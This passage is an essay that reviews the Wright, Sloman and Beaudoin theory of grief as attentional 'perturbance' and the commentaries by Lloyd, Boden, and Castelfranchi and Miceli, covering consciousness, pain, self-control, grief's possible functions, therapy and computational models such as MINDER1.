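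Beaudoin suggests that evolution may have contributed, because if separations in the past were often temporary, a mind that kept producing the motive to find a missing person would often have been right to do so. He also points to unfinished business among the living. A will that leaves money to each child "according to need" can keep a family arguing about what their father meant, and these arguments can produce new motives that concern him.

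The thoughts described so far come to the mourner involuntarily. *Desire Thinking as a Cognitive Mechanism of Yearning after Bereavement*, a study of 676 bereaved adults, examines whether desire thinking, a voluntary process that helps to set off cravings, might also underlie yearning for the dead. In bereavement, it includes deliberately imagining a reunion. Doing this for comfort is consistent with the theory, since a person can be in perturbance without trying to resist. But if deliberate thought about a motive helps to keep it insistent, a mourner who spends an evening imagining the dead person at the table could find it harder to put that person out of her mind at work the next day.

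## The commentaries and the authors' response

*Philosophy, Psychiatry, and Psychology* printed the article with commentaries by Lloyd, by Boden, and by Castelfranchi and Miceli. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) answered all three in the one-page *Response to the Commentaries*. The commentators were friendly, but they disagreed with the authors, and sometimes with each other, about how much of grief the theory covers. They thought several matters needed more work, including pain, since an explanation of why a mourner's thoughts keep coming back must also deal with the fact that they hurt.

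### Consciousness, set to one side

Many philosophers object that theories of this kind leave out experience. Suppose an engineer built a machine with motive generators, an attention filter and management processes, and the machine lost control of its attention when someone it was attached to died. These philosophers would say there might still be nothing it felt like to be that machine, in which case it would only be simulating grief. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin anticipated this objection and, in a sentence that Lloyd quotes, said they had "factored out" the "phenomenological problem".

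Lloyd thinks Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin conceded too much, because the mourners' reports they worked from already describe experience. If a woman says that thoughts of her son break in on everything she does, those interruptions are part of what her grief is like, and a theory that explains them has explained part of the experience. Lloyd claims only that the part left unexplained is now "noticeably slimmer".

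This seems right, but a critic could still distinguish explaining why a mourner has one experience rather than another from explaining why she has any experience at all. An attachment structure might explain why she thought of her son when she laid the table, but not why there is something it is like to have that thought.

Boden defends the decision to leave consciousness out on two grounds. First, she argues that although emotions involve conscious sensations, their effects on control and their dispositional side matter at least as much, and people often overlook these aspects. Second, nearly all theoretical psychologists do the same, either ignoring consciousness or taking it for granted and asking when it appears and disappears. She thinks this is wise because philosophers don't yet understand the concept, which she suspects is a "mixed bag" of related concepts.

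The second ground works better for some subjects than for others. A psychologist can study how people remember telephone numbers without a theory of consciousness, and few would object. But many people would say that the feeling is the main thing in grief, as Boden expects critics to say. Her first ground simply contradicts what they believe. The bereavement reports do support her, though, because much of what the mourners described was loss of control.

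Boden also compares the theory with the work of William McDougall, an early twentieth-century psychologist whose ideas she had tried to put in computational terms in 1965 and 1972. In her view, McDougall's "sentiment" corresponds to what the authors call a set of goals, and his "master sentiment" of self-regard corresponds to an agent's picture of what it is and ought to be. McDougall also described emotions as control mechanisms that let a person notice that some kind of motivation is building up, and that sometimes help or hinder the usual response.

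McDougall would have hated the result, because he held that no mechanism could explain consciousness or purposive behaviour. He attributed the pursuit of goals to a special energy that he called "horme". Boden presumes that no professional reader still believes in horme, but expects many to agree with McDougall about consciousness. McDougall thought people can monitor their motives because emotions are conscious. In the Birmingham architecture, meta-management does the monitoring, and the authors leave open the separate question of whether it has to be conscious.

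Sloman did return to that question, and Boden describes his answer in a chapter of *From Animals to Robots and Back*, a 2014 collection in Sloman's honour edited by Wyatt, Petters and Hogg. Sloman regards the mind as a virtual machine, a system of processes that runs on a brain somewhat as a chess program runs on a computer. He takes conscious sensations to be intermediate states of this machine, such as a temporary record of blue that the visual system makes while recognising a sky. Meta-management can sometimes inspect these records, and may need its own categories to classify them.

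According to Petters's chapter in the same book, Sloman and Chrisley argued in 2003 that a mind could develop such categories by sorting its own internal states. Other people have no access to those states, so they could not check what the categories refer to. This would explain why people struggle to describe sensations to each other. Petters still regards subjective feeling as a significant challenge for any theory of this type.

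Boden points out a strange consequence of the account. If the sensation is the intermediate state, and noticing it is something extra, a house-fly might have visual sensations that it can't be aware of. An unnoticed sensation of blue is perhaps acceptable, but an unnoticed pain is harder to accept, and pain is the part of grief that most needs explaining.

### A motive with no plan

Lloyd begins by observing that emotional pain is hard to describe and even hard to remember. People remember that they were in pain and that they hated it, but the memory is faint compared with the pain. The function of pain is much clearer, because it makes people want to be rid of something. In the article's terms, he suggests, pain is a motivator with very high insistence, which normally leads to a plan for removing the cause, as when someone stops to take a stone out of her shoe.

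No plan can remove the cause of grief, so the mourner can only fantasise or fall back on what Lloyd calls infant strategies of last resort, such as crying. He describes grief's pain as "a highly insistent motive meeting a vacuum where a plan should be", and proposes that the pain may simply be this breakdown. The state would be hateful because the insistent motive goes unanswered, and hard to describe or recall because, without a plan, it partly lacks content.

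But many hopeless wishes don't hurt. A music lover may wish she could have heard Mozart play, though no plan could make that happen. Lloyd can easily answer this example, since the music lover's wish isn't insistent. A boy infatuated with a film star who died before he was born is a harder case. He thinks about her all day, couldn't stop if he tried, and can't possibly meet her, yet he may enjoy being infatuated.

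Lloyd could reply that the boy's daydreams serve as a plan of sorts, but he allows that mourners have fantasy plans too, and theirs don't stop the pain. A better reply is that the proposal covers only aversive motives, which aim at getting rid of something, and the boy's motive isn't one. That answers the boy's case, but if the mourner's motive is aversive before it meets the vacuum, something has already made her situation hateful, so the collision can't be what makes it hateful.

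People can also be in pain when they do have a plan. A homesick child who is going home on Friday is still homesick on Wednesday. Someone who burns his hand on a pan knows what to do, but finds the burn hard to put into words. Lloyd himself notes that physical pain is hard to describe, so the lack of a plan can't be the general reason why pain is. Sloman and Chrisley's private categories would explain this better, because they would apply equally to burns and grief.

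In their reply, Wright and colleagues took Lloyd to be making the more modest point that a person suffers because events have violated an important motivator, discovers that nothing can be done, and then suffers even more from feeling helpless. They accepted that their architecture would have to accommodate this and promised to show later that it could.

The modest version is consistent with all these cases. The boy wasn't suffering to begin with, and the child would feel worse if her parents cancelled Friday. Helplessness also plausibly makes grief worse. But this version assumes the original suffering, which Lloyd was trying to explain.

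Mourners may not want the pain to stop. The philosopher Benbaji (2018) argues that the loss of a loved one gives a person reason to feel grief, so its painfulness is appropriate and gives her no reason to get rid of it. Bodily pain is different. A widow who readily takes painkillers for toothache might refuse a pill that stopped her minding her husband's death. Lloyd's proposal can allow for this if her motive is to have her husband back rather than to feel better.

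### Attention and the rest of grief

Castelfranchi and Miceli find perturbance potentially very interesting, as long as it is not reduced to disturbed attention. They consider "information processing", in the narrow sense that cognitive psychologists usually give it, insufficient for understanding human emotions. They prefer "motive processing", which they regard as the core of the article's own architecture. Their objection is therefore partly to the authors' description of the architecture rather than to the architecture itself. They also suspect that using grief as an example of lost control gives a partly distorted view of grief.

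Wright and colleagues replied that they meant "information processing" as engineers use it when they design software to control an aircraft. In an autopilot, for example, a reading that the plane is too low makes the plane climb. They claimed that, within a suitable architecture, states of this kind can have all the causal powers that pain and pleasure require. They admitted that this isn't obvious and left defending it for another occasion.

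The reply is a good answer to the worry that information can't move anybody to act, but it doesn't settle what perturbance disturbs. Beaudoin and colleagues later partly addressed that point, because the effects they count as perturbance include a shift to more concrete or more abstract thinking, and a mourner's showing sadness to other people while she is busy with something else. But they still define perturbance by its effects on executive processes.

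A grieving widower may have no trouble controlling his attention because nothing seems worth attending to. Food has no taste, he doesn't care whether he gets up, and no particular thought keeps returning. He seems to have too few insistent motives, where the theory would lead us to expect too many. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin could reasonably reply that perturbance explains one part of grief and that his condition is another. But then Castelfranchi and Miceli are right to worry about anyone who treats perturbance as the whole of grief.

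Castelfranchi and Miceli also criticise the article's account of self-control, which they treat as its other core notion. The authors' page contains no direct answer. A weakness here would matter a good deal, because the theory defines perturbance as a failure of one kind of self-control.

One difficulty is that self-control in the architecture is mainly control over thought, while in everyday speech the word also covers what people do. A widow who can't keep her husband out of her mind may run her shop impeccably, while her brother may be able to think about whatever he likes and still drink every night. In the theory's terms, her motives are insistent and his are intense. Most people would say that he, not she, lacks self-control, although she is the one in perturbance.

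### What grief is for

Castelfranchi and Miceli also object that the article unduly restricts grief's role in a person's mental life to "a need for cognitive reorganization" and neglects other functions that grief might have for feeling and motivation. The authors' reply doesn't address this objection.

A process can produce a change without having that change as its purpose. Rusting, for example, is a chemical change with no purpose. Defining grief as an extended process of reorganisation invites the reading that reorganisation is its purpose, but Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin may have meant to describe what happens in grief and leave its purpose open.

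In his 2026 essay, Beaudoin suggests two functions. First, the lasting pain of grief may be a powerful "learning signal" that records how much an attachment mattered and how bad it is to lose one. The lesson comes too late for the person who died, but it could protect others. A father whose child drowned in a river will keep his other children away from it. This explains sharp pain at the start better than pain that lasts for years, unless the lesson needs a lot of repetition.

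Such a signal might also be useful before anyone dies. If just thinking about a loss hurts, as it did for Lloyd when he was watching his daughter, people may take better care of those they still have.

Beaudoin's second suggestion is that persistent grieving shows other people how deep and lasting the mourner's commitments are. This could help the mourner if it makes others more willing to rely on them. An obvious objection is that people also grieve when nobody is watching. Beaudoin answers that the most effective way to signal commitment may be to feel it genuinely, so that the mourner is convinced too. He adds that this doesn't reduce grief to communication.

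These suggestions only partly meet the objection. They give grief functions besides reorganisation, as Castelfranchi and Miceli wanted, but Beaudoin offers them as possibilities, without evidence. Neither follows from the architecture, so someone could accept everything in the 1996 article and reject both. Beaudoin also still describes grief as "an extended process of mental reorganization", with signalling as an additional layer.

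Grief may have no function to neglect. Nesse (2005) reports that researchers can't yet agree even on how to frame the question of why people grieve. He warns that it may be wrong to assume that natural selection favoured grief because it was useful, as with physical pain, or that one bereavement is much like another. Grief could be a painful side effect of the ability to form attachments, in which case the attachments would have the function and the grief would not.

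### Essential or only unavoidable

Boden praised the authors for showing that emotions, "as controlling and scheduling mechanisms", are essential to any complex intelligent system with conflicting motives in a changing and unfriendly world. She hoped this would stop cognitive psychologists from treating emotion as a side issue. But Beaudoin and colleagues call perturbance, the state that Sloman and Croucher had originally called emotion, a side effect, and say that function belongs to the architecture and its mechanisms. Boden therefore seems to credit the authors with nearly the opposite of their view.

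The disagreement is partly about what "emotion" means. If Boden uses the word for the motive generators, the rules for insistence and the filter, then everyone agrees that an agent couldn't cope without emotions. But she seems to mean more than that. Her 2014 chapter still calls emotions control structures that allow an agent to choose, postpone or drop its goals, and it includes grief as an example. Grief seems unlikely to serve that purpose, because it disrupts a mourner's ability to manage goals.

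Sloman may have encouraged Boden's reading. She quotes his 1978 book, in which he wrote that intelligent robots will sometimes "have to feel the need for great urgency" when things go wrong. This sounds as though a robot needs the feeling, which is close to the interpretation he was complaining about by 2004.

When Beaudoin reproduced Boden's commentary in 2026, he added that perturbance "is not an optional feature of mind", but an emergent consequence of having many competing motives and flexible control. Something can be unavoidable without being essential, like friction in an engine, so he was not necessarily agreeing with her.

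A side effect can still matter a great deal. Beaudoin and colleagues attribute "considerable adaptive significance" to perturbance, because whatever controls executive processes controls the agent. Petters, in the volume edited by Wyatt and colleagues, notes that such losses of control are sometimes impairments but can also avert a disaster by speeding up or redirecting thought. For example, a daughter who can't stop going over her father's last symptoms may be useless at work for a month, but she may also have her own heart examined in time to catch a problem.

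A state doesn't have a function just because it has a useful result. A traffic jam can save someone's life by making them miss a doomed flight, but saving lives is not the function of traffic jams. For grief to have a function in the stronger sense, its good effects would have to help explain why people grieve. If Beaudoin's two suggestions are right, its effects do help explain this, and grief is a perturbance with a function. The 2020 paper's claim that perturbance is "afunctional" would then be true of the general concept but not of every kind of perturbance.

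### Therapy and working programs

Whether intrusive thoughts have a function matters for treatment. A therapist who regards them as a by-product can try to reduce them without much worry, but one who believes that they teach the mourner something, or show others something, would want to know what the patient might lose if they were reduced.

Boden thought the authors had laid the groundwork for a systematic approach to therapy, though she didn't describe a treatment. Presumably a therapist would work out which mechanism keeps a person's grief going and try to act on it. A mourner whose surroundings constantly set off new motives would need different help from one who can't postpone a thought once it arises.

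Not much seems to have come of this for grief. Beaudoin derived a bedtime imagining technique from the theory, but it is for people who can't sleep. In the third part of his essay on grief, he discusses works of art that he thinks can help people understand and alleviate it. He is especially fond of musicals, because they combine words with music, gesture and silence, and so can show emotion spread across several systems. He recommends a 2016 stage version of *Eugene Onegin*, which he reads partly as a story of grief for what might have been. This may be good advice, but people found comfort in songs long before there was a theory of perturbance, and only a trial could show whether the theory adds anything.

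Boden also looked forward to working programs, though she knew that the comparatively large number of models of emotion and personality built in the early days of artificial intelligence had been so crude that they were almost useless. Modelling the pursuit of even one goal was difficult. Castelfranchi and Miceli noted that other researchers had formalised and implemented rival designs further, such as "BDI" systems, which work with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, but they still found the Birmingham architecture more interesting for psychology.

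Wright and Sloman described MINDER1 a year later. Its simulated nursemaid performs worse as the number of babies rises, and Boden compares the nursemaid's state to anxiety in her 2014 chapter. But she stresses that the program models a very limited part of Sloman's theory, and that he still had no program for all of it. She thinks he lost readers because of this, particularly in the United States, where younger AI researchers dismissed anything that nobody had implemented.

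Wright and colleagues ended their 1996 reply by saying they believed that an important breakthrough in the study of mind was close, and that philosophers, therapists, brain scientists and others could work on it together. In 2020, Beaudoin and colleagues wrote that psychologists had largely overlooked perturbance, perhaps because the method is difficult and few people use it. Beaudoin recalls asking Klaus Scherer, whose theory of emotion is among the best known in psychology, whether he thought the attentional aspects of emotion were important, and Scherer seemed to say no.
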